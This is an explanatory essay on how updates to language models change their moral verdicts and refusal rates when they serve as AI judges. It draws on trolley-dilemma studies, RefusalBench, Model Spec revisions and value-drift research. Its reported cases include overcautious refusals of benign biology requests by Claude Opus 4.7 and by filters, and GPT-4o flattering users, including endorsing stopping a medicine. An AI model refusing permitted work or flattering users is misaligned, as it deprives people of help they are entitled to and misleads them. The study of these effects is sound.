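In the trolley problem, pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley from a track where it would kill five people to another where it would kill one. In the footbridge version, the only way to save the five is to push somebody off a bridge into the trolley's path. Utilitarians, who judge an action by the total good it does, would generally accept both actions.

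Pfeffer, Krügel and Uhl (2026) compared GPT-4o with o1-mini, which reasons before it answers, and reported that ChatGPT's answers to these two dilemmas became decidedly more utilitarian as its logical capabilities grew. If they were right, a developer who upgraded a system to a reasoning model would also change its moral judgements.

Himmelreich (2026) repeated the test in *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*. OpenAI had retired o1-mini, so Himmelreich used two later reasoning models, o3-mini and o3, alongside GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. The original prompt mentioned the trolley problem by name and asked, "Should I pull the lever?" Himmelreich also tried describing the scenario in full, and asking whether the action was morally permissible. The results below come from 100 requests for each combination.

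| Dilemma and prompt | GPT-4o answers "yes" | o3-mini answers "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, original prompt | 14% | 100% |
| Trolley, scenario described | 100% | 100% |
| Trolley, "morally permissible" | 99% | 100% |
| Footbridge, original prompt | 0% | 2% (refused 86%) |
| Footbridge, scenario described | 0% | 71% |
| Footbridge, "morally permissible" | 0% | 53% |

On the trolley problem, either change to the prompt removes the difference between GPT-4o and o3-mini. With the original prompt, GPT-4o said "no" to pulling the lever only 17% of the time, and in 69% of cases it refused or gave no clear answer. GPT-4o-mini, which, like GPT-4o, does not reason before answering, said "yes" every time. A pipeline that used the original prompt and moved from GPT-4o to o3-mini would have received far more approvals, mainly because the evasive answers stopped.

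Himmelreich attributes GPT-4o's evasions to safety training that reacts to a request for advice. This is plausible, but the wording "Should I" cannot be the whole explanation, because describing the scenario was enough to get a "yes" every time. The evasions may also have occurred partly because the prompt named the problem without describing it.

The footbridge result partly holds. When the prompt described the scenario, o3-mini endorsed pushing 71% of the time and o3 43%, while the other two models never endorsed it. With the original prompt, both reasoning models refused most often, and answered "no" more often than "yes". When asked whether pushing was permissible, o3 answered "yes" 9% of the time and GPT-4o-mini 92%.

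GPT-4o-mini's answers are less contradictory than they look, since an action can be permissible without being what one should do. The same distinction matters to the retailer. "May the agent turn down this claim?" and "Should the agent turn down this claim?" are different moral questions. If two judges were compared using a different question for each, any difference in their answers could be due to the question as much as the judge.

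### Reasoning switched on within one version

Pfeffer and colleagues compared different models, so they could not separate any effect of reasoning from the models' other differences. In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) kept each model's weights the same and changed only its reasoning setting. Five models each judged 100 scenarios three times in each mode, and Madur compared the majority verdicts.

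The flip rates were 1% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, 6% for GPT-5.5, 8% for DeepSeek-V3.1 and 9% for Qwen3.5. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% interval for Qwen3.5 of 4% to 15%. Answers also varied between reruns. Depending on the model and mode, the three answers to a scenario disagreed in up to 7 of 100 scenarios. The single changed verdict for Sonnet 4.6 is therefore not evidence that reasoning made a difference, and the larger flip rates may also be partly noise.

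The models also did different amounts of reasoning. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 33 tokens (words or pieces of words) of reasoning per scenario, and Qwen3.5 averaged 2,639. Sonnet's verdicts may have been stable because it reasoned so little, so the result does not show that longer reasoning would not change them. Gemini's low flip rate is also hard to interpret, because its lowest setting reduces reasoning without switching it off.

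The models' stated reasons changed more than their verdicts. Each model labelled its answer with the ethical theory behind it, such as utilitarianism, and the label changed in 9% to 19% of scenarios. A retailer whose staff read the AI judge's explanations could notice a change in them even if nearly all the decisions stayed the same.

Reasoning may also make a model more even-handed. In ten sets of scenarios, Madur changed only details of the people involved, such as their religion or age. DeepSeek's verdict varied within three of the sets when reasoning was off and within one when it was on. Ten sets are too few to establish an effect, but a retailer should check for even-handedness after changing the reasoning setting, because it could change even if the flip rate on other cases stayed the same.

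Huang's results suggest that more reasoning can correct one bias and leave another. At maximum effort, Sonnet 4.6's bias towards the last option nearly disappeared, going from −0.13 to −0.02, but its bias towards a particular word remained. As Luna's effort increased, its tendency to affirm fell from +0.42 to +0.32 and then +0.22, while its combined b on yes-or-no questions hardly changed. An evaluator who looked only at the yes-or-no results would have concluded that reasoning had no effect on Luna.

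### Rewording the case and rearranging the prompt

Models' verdicts depend on how a case is described as well as on the question that follows. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, tested four models on 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict and ask who is to blame. Small edits, such as changing the weather or removing one sentence, flipped 7.5% of the verdicts. The models also gave different verdicts on 4% to 13% of unedited posts when rerun, so most of those flips could be random variation between runs.

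Retelling the story from another point of view had a much larger effect, flipping 24.3% of verdicts. These versions removed the forum's language and described the same conflict either as an ordinary first-person account or in the third person. Two reviewers checked 100 edited posts of all kinds and agreed that every one preserved the central conflict.

In the refund system, the judge's verdicts can therefore change when somebody updates the agent. One version of the agent might write, "I am turning down this claim because it is three days late", and the next might write, "The agent turns down a late claim". The judge would be the same model with the same instructions, but it would be reading a third-person account instead of a first-person one. A log that recorded only the judge's version would not show why the verdicts changed.

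When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a line in which the narrator denied having done anything wrong, models often blamed the narrator more. A line saying that other people thought the narrator had overreacted also increased the blame. Neither line added facts about the conflict, but an agent could make either kind of remark when describing its own plans.

The arrangement of the prompt had the largest effect. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva varied whether the model gave its verdict before or after its explanation, and whether the instructions were in the system prompt or beside the story. Verdicts from different structured prompts agreed only 67.6% of the time. The effect is probably smaller in ordinary cases, because the sample for this test contained equal numbers of each main verdict, including "no one at fault", which was especially likely to change. The difference is still large for a change that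 a developer might make while tidying up a prompt.

Other studies of rewording reported different levels of consistency, but they also measured it differently. In Madur's study, which counted two-way verdicts, each model gave the same verdict to both wordings in at least nine of ten pairs. Wang and Koch (2026), in *Beyond Sycophancy*, used a seven-point scale, on which a small change in leaning can produce a different answer. They found that a model's most likely answer stayed the same across three wordings in only 50% to 75% of dilemmas, though the models still ranked the dilemmas in much the same order, with rank correlations of at least 0.87.

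A rewording that took a point off most scores would make the retailer's agent stop more often but keep the refund steps in the same order, so a high rank correlation does not show that the agent will behave as before.

### What to hold constant when comparing versions

A retailer that wants to know how a new judge will affect its system should test the old and new versions with the same input and settings. Both should get the same wording and point of view in each refund case, the same question, the same answer options in the same order, and instructions in the same position. The order of verdict and explanation should also match, as should the randomness and reasoning settings. The retailer should count refusals and unclear answers separately. Otherwise, if the old version evaded questions as GPT-4o did and the new one answers them, the difference will look like a change of moral opinion.

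The retailer should also run the two versions over the same period. Himmelreich sent the same trolley prompt to one GPT-4o snapshot on two dates nine days apart, and the share of "yes" answers fell from 30% to 14%. If the retailer compares new results with the old judge's scores from last month, it may wrongly attribute such a change to the new version. Alternating requests between the two versions makes this mistake much less likely.

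The same prompt can pull two versions in different directions, as it did with Sonnet 4.5 and Sonnet 5, so identical prompts are not enough to establish whether the judge's moral leanings have changed. The retailer needs several forms of the question and should put every form to both versions. Across the forms, approving should occur as often as opposing, and the two labels and the two positions should each be used equally often. If the leaning z stays the same while b changes, the difference lies in the form of the answer. The test should include many borderline cases, where both kinds of change are easiest to see.

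Sometimes the retailer cannot match the settings because the new version does not allow reasoning to be turned off. If the old version can run either way, the retailer can test it in both modes. Suppose the old judge approves 40% of refund steps without reasoning and 52% with it, and the new judge, which always reasons, approves 55%. Of the 15-point rise, 12 points come from turning on reasoning and 3 from changing the version. The retailer should also record how much reasoning each version produced, because if the old judge wrote 30 tokens per case and the new one 2,000, those 3 points still combine the effects of longer reasoning and the version change.

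## Refusals across Claude Opus 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7

GPT-4o's evasive answers to the trolley problem would have deprived a pipeline of its verdicts on just one dilemma. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) found that an update can also make a model decline ordinary requests across a whole field, in this case biology. They wrote 47 groups of three requests for help with protein research. The requests in a group describe the same task and differ only in the protein. The benign request involves a human protein with no safety flags, the borderline request involves one from a dangerous microbe, and the dual-use request involves one that is a toxin or comes from an organism under the strictest controls. "Dual-use" means that the same research could serve medicine or do harm.

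In May 2026 the researchers sent all 141 prompts to 19 models, including three successive versions of Claude Opus. Each model received each prompt five times, with a short system prompt that asked for a helpful research assistant. Three other models then judged whether each response answered or refused the request.

| Share of requests refused | Opus 4.5 | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 33.3% | 76.6% |
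| Borderline | 91.9% | 91.5% | 96.2% |
| Dual-use | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed on only six of 703 matched attempts, with each model refusing three that the other answered. Opus 4.6 and 4.7 differed on 113 (16%), and in 112 of those Opus 4.7 refused where Opus 4.6 had answered. When each prompt is scored by the majority of its five attempts, Opus 4.7 refused 23 prompts that Opus 4.6 had answered, and answered none that Opus 4.6 had refused. Of the 23, 21 were benign and two were borderline.

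The count of prompts is the safer evidence, because five attempts at one prompt are not independent. If the version made no difference, a changed prompt would be equally likely to move either way, and the chance of 23 changes in the same direction would be about one in four million. Rerun noise is not a plausible explanation either, because the 0.9% flip rate between Opus 4.5 and 4.6 is a rough upper limit on their average rerun noise. On average, two versions cannot agree with each other more often than they agree with themselves when rerun.

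These prompts asked for research help, not a moral verdict, so they are only indirect evidence about judges. But a judge has to read the step it is judging, so the same content could trigger a refusal. Suppose a laboratory has an agent that designs proteins for new medicines, and Opus 4.6 approves each step. If the laboratory moved to Opus 4.7, the new judge might refuse to assess most steps that involve harmless human proteins, and the agent would stop. Retrying would seldom help. The 23 prompts account for 115 attempts, close to the 112 that changed from an answer to a refusal, so Opus 4.7 probably refused these prompts nearly every time.

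The effect would depend on the laboratory's work. Of the 21 new refusals of benign requests, 18 were of requests to design or modify a protein, and three were of requests to predict a protein's structure or plan a protocol. The effect would also depend on how the laboratory tested the new judge, because a test with only dangerous requests would have shown no change.

### Youden's J

Weidener and colleagues summarised how well each version told the two kinds of request apart with Youden's J, a measure from medical testing. It counts the refusal of a dual-use request as a correct detection and the refusal of a benign one as a false alarm:

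J = share of dual-use requests refused − share of benign requests refused

A model that refuses every dual-use request and no benign ones has a J of 1. A model that refuses both equally often has a J of 0, however many it refuses. For the three versions of Opus, the calculation is:

- Opus 4.5: 1.000 − 0.329 = 0.671
- Opus 4.6: 1.000 − 0.333 = 0.667
- Opus 4.7: 1.000 − 0.766 = 0.234

The first term was already at its maximum in Opus 4.5, so further refusals could only lower J or leave it unchanged. The whole fall of 0.433 between Opus 4.6 and 4.7 comes from more refusals of benign requests.

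For the same reason, the test could not have detected an improvement in recognising danger. Weidener and colleagues also wrote 15 prompts with openly harmful aims, but all three versions refused these every time. Opus 4.7 may be harder to trick than its predecessors, which would partly make up for the extra refusals, but the study did not include attempts to get around the safeguards.

J also counts refusal as the correct response to every dual-use request, although these prompts describe legitimate research. A vaccine laboratory might consider some of those refusals false alarms too.

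Even so, J shows differences between models that the refusal rate alone does not. Kimi K2.6, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, refused 94.6% of all prompts, the most of any model, but its J was only 0.038 because it refused nearly all the benign ones. Grok 4.20, from xAI, refused 46.3% and had the highest J, 0.787.

### Whether the model or a filter refused

A model can decline a request because of its training, or a filter can block the request or the answer. The laboratory gets no verdict in either case. Pinning the version keeps the model the same, but the filter can still change.

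Weidener and colleagues attribute Anthropic's high refusal rates to the access path, which is everything between the user's request and the response, including any filters. Their main evidence is the reasons for the refusals, which they sorted into 16 codes. Of 2,223 refusals from four Anthropic models, 2,218 (99.8%) had the safety-policy code. A filter would return much the same message each time, whereas a model that weighed each request would presumably give more varied reasons, such as concern about a particular microbe or a lack of information.

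This figure is partly a product of the coding, because the benchmark could assign that code to a response that arrived marked as filtered without consulting the judges. The marks are better evidence. Every Anthropic refusal of the 15 openly harmful prompts had one, as did the vast majority of Anthropic's refusals in a follow-up test.

That follow-up used 36 of the main prompts and four system prompts, one of which told the models to refuse whenever they were in doubt. With that instruction, Amazon Nova Pro's refusal rate rose from 0.6% to 86.7%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6's stayed at 80.6%. Sonnet's rate on benign requests also stayed the same, at 41.7%, although it had room to rise. If the refusals had come from Sonnet itself rather than the filter, the instruction should have had some effect. The system prompt may still have some influence on the filter, because Sonnet's benign refusals rose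 to 61.7% when the prompt described the user as a qualified biomedical researcher.

The similar refusal rates of Anthropic's models also suggest a shared filter. Opus 4.5, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 refused 75.0%, 75.0% and 74.6% of prompts, and their rates were nearly the same in each risk category. Three models would be unlikely to match so closely if the refusals came from the models themselves. On this reading, Opus 4.7 refused more because Anthropic gave it a stricter filter.

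None of this proves that the change from Opus 4.6 to 4.7 was in the filter, because Weidener and colleagues could not test the model and the filter separately. They also suggest that training on human feedback may have made Opus 4.7 overcautious, which would mean the change was in the weights. But filters are a common cause of refusals in this field. Wintermute and colleagues (2026) tested 16 combinations of model and agent software on biology tasks and found that most refusals came from providers' filters, before the agent had begun to reason.

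If a filter was responsible, the figures for Opus 4.5 and 4.6 describe those versions as Anthropic served them in May 2026. Either might have refused more or fewer of the same prompts when it was first released.

### Claude Fable 5 in its first months

Claude Fable 5 is a clearer case, because Anthropic announced changes to its filters separately from changes to the model. When Anthropic released the model on 9 June 2026, classifiers screened requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, along with attempts to copy the model's abilities. If a classifier flagged a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead and the user saw a notice. Anthropic made the filters too broad at first so it could release the model sooner, and most biology requests went to Opus 4.8.

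The boundary seems to have moved within days. According to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's Fable is the most locked-down public model we've ever seen*, the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to Opus 4.8 the day after release, but Fable 5 answered it normally soon afterwards. A single question is weak evidence, since one close to the boundary might get a different result on a rerun.

Another early change is better documented. Anthropic had planned to secretly lower the quality of Fable 5's answers to people who appeared to be developing advanced language models. After strong criticism, it announced within about a day that it would instead switch those users to Opus 4.8 and tell them. An AI judge affected by the original plan would have kept returning verdicts in the usual form, so error checks and refusal counts would not have revealed the drop in quality.

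Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 on 12 June because of US export controls. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced the model's return on 1 July with a new cybersecurity classifier, which flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A software company that used Fable 5 to approve a coding agent's steps could therefore have received more refusals from the same model in July than in June.

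Biology users complained again after the return. NDTV Profit reported that the safeguards had flagged school-level questions, including one about how a caterpillar becomes a butterfly. These reports do not show that the biology filter had become stricter, because they came from users' screenshots and the filter had been very broad from the start.

In August Anthropic loosened its biology restrictions. According to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company rewrote the classifier's rules and retrained the classifier, which reduced the number of biology requests passed to another model by about 85% in its own tests. Virology, toxicology and molecular design remained restricted. Flagged requests now went to Claude Opus 5 instead of Opus 4.8.

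If the protein laboratory had pinned Fable 5 as its judge in June and accepted the fallback to another model, most of its protein-design steps would have gone to Opus 4.8 that month. By August they would have gone to Opus 5, even though the laboratory had not changed the version it pinned.

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that are probably harmless, to reduce the chance of missing a harmful one. It calls this a safety margin, and gave Fable 5 a much larger one than it gave any earlier model. A larger margin risks more false alarms, so its effect on J depends on how many more harmful requests it catches.

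A reported fall in false positives can also reflect a change in what the provider permits. *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that Anthropic's newest cybersecurity safeguards produce 60% fewer false positives. This is partly because Anthropic now allows the model to look for software vulnerabilities. Some requests that the filter correctly blocked under the old rules are now allowed, so the reduction doesn't come entirely from the filter making fewer mistakes under the same rules.

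### Model families that refuse less

Other updates have reduced refusals. Ford, Van Doren and Dix (2026) tested two generations of four model families on 726 prompts in *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs*. Professional testers wrote the prompts to draw out harmful answers. Half the prompts were text only, and half also included images. Human raters scored how harmful each response was and marked outright refusals.

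| Older and newer model | Successful attacks, older | Successful attacks, newer | Refusals in the newer model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, GPT-5 | 19% | 27% | Fewer |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5, Sonnet 4.5 | 9% | 19% | Fewer |
| Pixtral 12B, Pixtral Large | 62% | 55% | Slightly fewer |
| Qwen VL Plus, Qwen Omni | 39% | 34% | Slightly more |

The success rates come from the appendix. Ford and colleagues describe the changes as +8%, +10%, −7% and −5%, but these are differences in percentage points. Their main text also gives lower rates for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 3.5, which would imply larger rises than those stated.

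In the GPT and Claude families, refusals fell and successful attacks rose. Mistral's Pixtral refused slightly less but also produced less harmful content, so a model can answer more requests and still become safer. The GPT average combines opposite trends for images and text. Attacks with images succeeded 9% of the time against GPT-4o and 27% against GPT-5, while the rate for text alone fell from 30% to 26%. A developer whose judge reads only text would have wrongly concluded from the average that the newer model was easier to attack.

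Ford and colleagues used the providers' APIs, so they could not tell whether training or filters caused these changes. Some pairs are also not simple updates. For example, Pixtral Large is much bigger than Pixtral 12B.

These results do not conflict with the rise in Opus 4.7's refusals, because the two studies tested different requests. Ford and colleagues used prompts that a model should usually refuse, whereas most of Opus 4.7's new refusals were to requests it should have answered. An update that makes a model less willing to refuse could look like an improvement on RefusalBench and a decline on Ford and colleagues' test. A developer needs to test both kinds of request to see whether a model has become more or less willing to refuse, and whether it has become better at telling the two kinds apart.

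Open-weight models provide examples where a provider's filter is an unlikely cause, because anyone can run them without using a provider's API. Plaza-del-Arco, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *No for Some, Yes for Others*, asked 16 such models to classify how offensive a text was, which is close to what a moral judge does. They counted a refusal as false because the task was harmless. The models are now old, but their refusal rates changed in opposite directions:

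- In Meta's Llama family, false refusals fell from 76.5% for Llama2-7B to 23.5% for Llama3-8B and 6.1% for Llama3.1-8B.
- In Google's Gemma family, they rose from 0.2% for Gemma-7B to 13.2% for Gemma2-9B.

Each prompt behind these figures told the model to answer as a person of a particular race, religion, gender or disability status. Without that instruction, Gemma2-9B refused almost nothing. A developer who tested the update without such instructions would have missed the problem, and might have discovered it later when asking the judge to answer as a particular kind of customer.

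The measured fall in Llama's refusals may partly reflect a change in wording, because Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues identified refusals by stock phrases such as "I cannot". Refusals also didn't fall on every task. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) tested Llama on ToxiGen, a collection of toxic and harmless statements about demographic groups, and found that unnecessary refusals rose slightly, from 6.6% for Llama-2-7B to 8.6% for Llama-3.1-8B. A developer therefore cannot assume that a new version that refuses less on one task will refuse less on another.

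### Refusals that depend on the interface

The models in *RefusalBench* refused to help with research. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) asked models to rate the scientific credibility of a claim from 0 to 100. The claim starts with accepted ideas in evolutionary biology and draws an unsupported ethnonationalist conclusion. Some models refused to give a score. The task calls for a judgement about evidence more than morals, but it has the same form as the refund judge's task.

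In November 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 refused to score the claim in all 15 attempts through Anthropic's website, saying that a score would lend it credibility. Through the API, the same version gave the claim a score of 25 in all 20 attempts. The weights were presumably the same, so the difference probably came from something the website added, such as its system prompt. A developer who tested the model as a judge on the website would have planned for refusals and then received scores through the API.

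The refusals had stopped by February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 scored the claim at 15 on the website. Scarso and colleagues describe this as the loss of a refusal in the next release, but Opus 4.5 came between the version that refused and Opus 4.6. On the API, neither Opus 4.1 nor Opus 4.5 refused, but the score fell from 25 to 15. An update can therefore remove a refusal on one interface and change a score on the other.

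GPT-5.1 Chat showed the opposite pattern and refused through the API. It declined six of 20 attempts in November and three of 20 in February, even with randomness set to zero. Its successor, GPT-5.2 Chat, declined none of 20 and had an average score of 24.5, compared with about 17 for GPT-5.1 Chat when it did answer. The difference between three refusals in 20 and none could easily be chance, but chance is a less likely explanation when both months are combined, giving nine refusals in 40.

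Grok 4's scores on xAI's website also changed without a new version number. In late October 2025 they ranged from 10 to 92, and about two weeks later they were all between 70 and 75, while the API average stayed at 24.8. xAI had documented no change, but Scarso and colleagues attribute the shift to an update, and Elon Musk had shared a post about new system prompts around that time. But xAI may also have switched the website to another model, because the new scores are close to the 70 that Grok 4 Fast gave through the API later in November.

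## Changes made on purpose: OpenAI's Model Spec and ChatGPT updates

Providers also change their models' moral behaviour deliberately, and some publish their aims. OpenAI's Model Spec sets out how its models should handle conflicting instructions, risky requests and sensitive topics. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) call it a "north star" that OpenAI keeps adjusting its systems to follow. A retailer can learn from it how OpenAI wants its models to change, but can't use it to predict how the current version will score a refund step.

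The rules in the Model Spec have different levels of authority. Developers and users cannot override root-level rules, but they can override user-level and guideline-level defaults, as OpenAI (2025) explained in an earlier edition. Overriding a user-level default takes an explicit instruction, while context alone can override a guideline. OpenAI can therefore change what a model should do by moving a rule to another level without rewording it.

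### The revision of 29 October 2026

On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Faithfulness is the foundation. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), OpenAI means that the model should work out what OpenAI, the developer and the user want and value, rather than obey literally, and should use its judgement where it cannot be sure. OpenAI maintains that the document already contained the five values and that the new structure explains the reasons behind the rules.

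Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a newsletter about AI, compared the new text with the old and found the two similar in philosophy and practice. OpenAI left the red lines and the basic order of authority alone. The main differences are in the details:

| Subject | Before 29 October | Since 29 October |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling and reporting side effects | Root-level rule | User-level rule |
| Style | Detailed guidance | Most of it removed |
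| Main sources of risk | Misaligned goals, execution errors, harmful instructions | Manipulation by third parties, failures originating with the model, harmful instructions from users or developers |
| Use of context and memory | No section of its own | New section on using them proportionately and respecting privacy |
| Name for the model | "The assistant" | "GPT" |

OpenAI retired the style guidance because it wants the form of an answer to follow each user's language, culture and preferences. A retailer that needs only a number from its judge should therefore ask for one explicitly. Mowshowitz objects that some of the deleted text, including user-level sections on loving humanity and being curious, was about more than style. This is speculation, but a later model that learned less warmth towards people might be more tolerant of a curt rejection letter, so an edit that OpenAI classes as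 stylistic could affect a moral verdict.

### A rule with less authority

Mowshowitz quotes the changelog's entry on side effects: "Makes 'Control and communicate side effects' a user-level principle." Suppose the retailer's fastest refund method also deletes the staff's notes on the order, and the retailer tells its agent to use that method and not to report the deletions.

If the agent runs on an OpenAI model, the old text would require it to limit or report the deletions anyway, because the retailer could not override a root-level rule. The agent might refuse to pay the refund unless it could also report what it had deleted. Under the new text, the retailer's explicit instruction can be enough for the agent to proceed. A judge that applied the same text as the agent might give this step a score of 4 before the revision and 7 after it.

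Without the retailer's instruction, the two texts would lead to the same result, because controlling and reporting side effects is still the default. Even with the instruction, the verdict might not change. Mowshowitz mentions that, according to Claude Opus, the edit made no functional change, given what users could already do. The Model Spec governs GPT's own conduct, and a GPT model need not apply the same rules when it judges another agent. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that OpenAI acknowledges its current models do not yet fully reflect the revision, so the date of the new text is a poor guide to when any verdict will change.

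### From written rules to trained behaviour

A model acquires most of its rules in post-training, which usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to imitate example answers. In preference optimisation, it learns from pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. Developers can use a written rule to choose examples, or have a language model grade answers against it. But every example also has a length, a tone and often an opinion, and the model can learn those too, so training can have side effects even if the rule is clear.

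In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured when models pick up such opinions. They put four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families, with 3 to 8 billion weights, through both stages. At intervals, they asked each model 550 questions, five times each, on 11 topics such as immigration and abortion. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely it was that each answer supported the topic, opposed it or was neutral. Its classifications matched the researchers' own in 92% of a sample of 100.

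They define value drift as the average probability of a stance at the end of a training stage minus the average at the start. It measures change within one model during training, not between two released versions.

Fine-tuning changed the models' stances quickly. On immigration, the probability that the smaller Llama model gave a neutral answer rose by 0.38 when the researchers fine-tuned it on WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Most of that rise came in the first 9% of training. With Alpaca, a set of machine-written tasks, the probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01 and that of a supportive answer by 0.15. These shifts matched the stances in the datasets, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of the Alpaca examples were supportive. Developers normally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, so the change in stance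 was a side effect.

Preference optimisation with two standard datasets had less effect. Bhatia and colleagues describe the result as minimal to no drift, which understates some of their own figures. On climate change, SimPO and PPO, two of their three training algorithms, raised support by 0.27 and 0.20 respectively, but on abortion no stance moved by more than 0.13 under any of the three.

The researchers suspected that the preferred and rejected answers in standard datasets were too similar in their values to teach the model much about them. Most pairs differed in wording, length or tone. To test this, they generated 9,453 pairs in which one answer supported a position and the other opposed it. When they marked the supportive answers as better, the effect depended heavily on the algorithm. The third algorithm, DPO, raised the small Llama model's support for immigration by 0.53. SimPO raised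 it by 0.15 and PPO not at all, probably because PPO penalises the model for moving away from its fine-tuned behaviour.

These models are small, and political opinions are only a rough stand-in for verdicts on refunds. However, Bhatia and colleagues cite later work by Engels and colleagues, who found that fine-tuning also drives the safety properties of Google's Gemini. The risk for the retailer is that a provider could fine-tune a model on new examples to make it better at following instructions and also change its moral leanings. The provider would probably mention only the improvement in following instructions in its release notes.

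### Where the rules conflict or leave room

Even a model that has learned the written rules well needs a way to decide when two of them conflict. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, generated such conflicts. They started from 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in ordinary use, drew 150,000 random pairs, and had language models write requests that set the two values in each pair against each other. In one request, somebody about to address a board wants a paragraph guaranteeing, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve IT costs.

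Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 6 on how strongly it favoured each of the two values. They calculated the standard deviation of the twelve scores for each value and used the larger of the two as the level of disagreement. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 of about 300,000 scenarios.

To find out whether the rules were partly responsible, the researchers checked five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time. All five failed the check in 9.7% of the scenarios where they disagreed most, compared with 0.7% where they disagreed least. If the rules permitted an acceptable answer, joint failures should have been rarer where the models disagreed more, because five very different answers are more likely to include an acceptable one than five similar answers. In some of the joint failures,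 every available answer broke a rule. For example, giving information with a possible research use broke a safety restriction, while withholding it broke the rule to assume good intentions.

The compliance check is the part of the study most like the retailer's system. Three models, Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, each received the complete Model Spec and judged whether answers complied with it. Of 5,000 answers, Claude flagged 48.1% as non-compliant or ambiguous, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%. Each pair of models agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers.

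Strictness alone did not explain Claude's disagreements with o3, so lowering Claude's threshold would not have made the two agree. When a user asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, the model under test supplied it. Claude faulted the answer as inaccurate because of the omissions, but o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. On a question about how banks assess loans, o3 faulted the answer for lacking a financial disclaimer, while Claude passed it as educational.

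A retailer that keeps its refund policy word for word but replaces the AI judge could get different verdicts for the same reason. The judges would probably disagree less often than those in the study by Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, because the study looked for difficult cases and compared judges from different companies instead of successive versions. Its results also depend on how the judges read the rules, since the researchers had no agreed set of correct answers.

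The 2026 revision does not remove the problem, because its five values can also conflict. Some of its worked examples are also easy. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* describes one in which a user tells GPT to get a $150 flight-change fee waived by any means, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved travellers. GPT may not invent a death in the family, and must instead tell the user that it failed and ask whether they will pay. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers like this and give little guidance on hard cases.

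A harder case is whether a refund agent that turns down a claim should mention that managers can make exceptions. It could stay silent out of faithfulness to the retailer's intent, or tell the customer out of respect for human agency. Two versions that had both learned the five values could still choose differently.

### Less flattery, with side effects

The Model Spec already discouraged flattery when OpenAI released one of its most flattering models. In February 2025 OpenAI wanted its models to act as a "firm sounding board" rather than hand out praise, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is thinking about a "grown-up mode"*. Two months later OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, because it flattered users too much. Users shared screenshots of the updated model praising whatever they wrote, and one reported that it had supported their decision to stop taking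 a medicine.

According to a separate Infobae article (2026), OpenAI said it had given too much weight to users' immediate ratings, such as a thumbs-up, and the model had then moved towards supportive but insincere answers. This fits what Bhatia and colleagues found with their artificial pairs. If people consistently reward the more flattering of two answers, the preference data strongly favours flattery, whatever the written rules recommend.

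A judge that tends to flatter and agree would be a particular problem for the retailer because the agent writes the description of each step. The judge might give "I have reviewed this claim carefully and am confident it should be turned down" a higher score than "I plan to turn down this claim", even though the first gives no more evidence.

On 29 October 2026, the day it published the new Model Spec, OpenAI also dated an update to GPT-6 Luna, the model in ChatGPT's free and Go plans. It wanted shorter answers with less flattering language. The shared date does not mean that the new rules caused the update. OpenAI published these results for the new version and the one from 7 October:

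| OpenAI's test | 7 October version | 29 October version |
|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, adjusted for length | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | 51.73 | 48.68 |

All five HealthBench scores fell with the new version. These tests mark answers to health questions against criteria written by doctors, so they do not measure moral judgement. The new version also made more factual errors on all six of OpenAI's measures, though still fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna, the model from August.

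The average health answer became about 12% shorter, from 3,361 to 2,970 characters, which leaves less room for the points that earn marks. But the main HealthBench score already adjusts for length, so brevity may not be the whole explanation. The 3.05-point fall on MentalHealthBench is probably more than noise. OpenAI gives a standard error of about 0.97 points for the new version. If the old version's was similar and the two were independent, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.4 points (√(0.97² + 0.97²)), less than half the fall.

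Infobae, citing the technology site Mixed, notes that OpenAI's announcement gave no comparative results for flattery. The public therefore has better figures for the side effects than for the intended improvement.

### Empathy and safety after GPT-4o

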